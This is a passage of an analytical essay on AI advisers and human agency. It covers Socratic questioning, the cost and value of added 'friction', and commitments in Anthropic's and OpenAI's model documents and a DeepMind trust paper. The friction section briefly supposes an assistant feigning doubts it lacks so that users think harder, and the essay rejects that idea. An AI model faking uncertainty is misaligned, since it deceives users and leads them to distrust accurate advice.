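Phrasing a verdict as a question isn't enough to make someone think. Most people would hear "Are you sure you want the steak?" as advice to order something else. A direct claim can make someone think if they treat it as something to argue with. So whether the design works depends partly on the user's attitude. They have to take the adviser seriously enough to make an effort, but not so seriously that they just accept what it says. That seems hard with an adviser known for being right, because a calibrated user would want to know its answer.

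Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also criticise advisers that start from a list of the user's own values and work out what these imply. They worry that people who have entered their values will think the moral work is done and stop questioning those values. This counts against Howell's suggestion that such advice is less troubling than advice that supplies new values. An adviser could reduce the problem by sometimes asking whether the list is still right, though the user would have to tolerate the question.

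The paper acknowledges that moral thinking is tiring and that people may find it infuriating to have their inconsistencies pointed out. It argues for the Socratic design but reports no experiment.

### Is friction worth it when the advice is right?

Designers call these added steps friction. They seem to add little time to a single decision. In the trial by Sekwenz and colleagues, people took 32 seconds longer when given arguments than when given a correct recommendation. Over 50 decisions a week, that delay would add up to about 27 minutes. People don't always dislike the extra work. Su and colleagues found no significant change in satisfaction or frustration, though they note that earlier designs that made people reason before seeing AI advice were often less convenient to use.

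A more serious drawback is that people reject some good advice. On the scale used earlier, a correct answer is worth 1 and making the decision oneself is worth λ. If arguments lead to 4.7 fewer correct answers per 100 decisions, then, ignoring the extra time, they are worth having when λ is above about 0.05. Bartling and colleagues' experiment implied a λ of roughly 0.14, so many people might accept that loss of accuracy. But it is worth accepting only if they weigh the arguments, rather than glancing at them and picking the longer list. Participants in one of the 2024 experiments mostly didn't weigh them.

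Friction can also support users' later ability. Bastani and colleagues found that students did worse on an exam after practising with ChatGPT, and also tested a tutor with safeguards. According to Su and colleagues, such safeguards, if careful, can keep the benefits of a chatbot while reducing the later harm. Su and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early AI access helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could impair their thinking when they had enough.

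These are good reasons for friction when someone chooses a career or learns a skill, but not when they pay a gas bill. Even then, an assistant that makes users deliberate against their wishes could be accused of what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. It would be better to let people decide in advance when they want friction. Someone could ask the assistant to give plain answers about bills and travel, but to ask questions first about friends, family and free time. They could still ask for a verdict whenever they wanted one. People who have stopped caring about their decisions probably won't ask for questions, though, so the default setting would matter most for them.

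Friction shouldn't work by making an accurate AI look unreliable. An assistant could get people to think harder by expressing doubts it has no grounds for, but they would then trust it less than they should. Asking the teacher what she thinks before giving a forecast avoids this problem, because it doesn't mislead her about how good the forecast is.

### What do developers commit to?

Two leading developers have published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers both reliance and people's ability to think for themselves. Anthropic says in its introductory post, *Claude's new constitution*, that it uses the document in training but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five main values.

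In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google DeepMind researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) make more detailed proposals about what people should be able to expect from AI systems that find, judge and produce knowledge. Their recommendations don't commit the company to anything.

The table sorts the main provisions into those that help people trust an AI as much as it deserves and those that protect something people could lose even when their trust is correct.

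| Provision | Source | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| People may depend on an AI as they do on a good doctor, if it is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is | Anthropic | Calibration |
| Developers test an AI against agreed standards of competence in a field before deploying it widely | Marchal and colleagues | Calibration |
| The AI is open about its uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge | Marchal and colleagues | Calibration |
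| The AI can show its evidence, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion | Marchal and colleagues | Calibration and ownership |
| Users' reliance is of a kind they would endorse on reflection | Anthropic | Something beyond calibration |
| Users make the decisions that are theirs to make | Anthropic | Something beyond calibration |
| Human agency is one of the values that guide the model | OpenAI | Something beyond calibration |
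| The AI supports people's reasoning instead of replacing it | Marchal and colleagues | Something beyond calibration |

Marchal and colleagues want an AI to show its evidence so that people can check its conclusions and prove them wrong. An assistant that said "I'd recommend the job if the pay were $300 a month higher" would also give the teacher something she could tell her family, though she would still have to decide whether she agreed. The researchers warn that long explanations are hard to follow, and that people may ignore them or trust the AI more just because it gave an explanation.

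The provisions that go beyond calibration are less specific. Anthropic's test of what people would endorse on reflection sensibly allows for differences between people, since not everyone who asks Claude for code wants to learn programming. But as described earlier, years of delegating may have produced the endorsement. Claude also has to guess what a user would endorse, often from a single message.

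Marchal and colleagues give an example of supporting someone's reasoning. Instead of offering to turn a user's notes into an essay, the assistant could ask what they think of the structure, if they want that kind of help. This condition avoids paternalism, but it also means that a user who prefers a finished essay can have one. The Model Spec seems to imply the same, since it makes faithfulness to what people intend the foundation of the other values and treats their instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. So if the teacher asked only for a verdict, she would probably get one.

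Commercial pressure also favours assistants that give a verdict over those that encourage critical thinking. Marchal and colleagues expect some users to find the latter unhelpful or pedantic. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably. A developer that promised to encourage critical thinking but trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore weaken that behaviour without making any answer less accurate.
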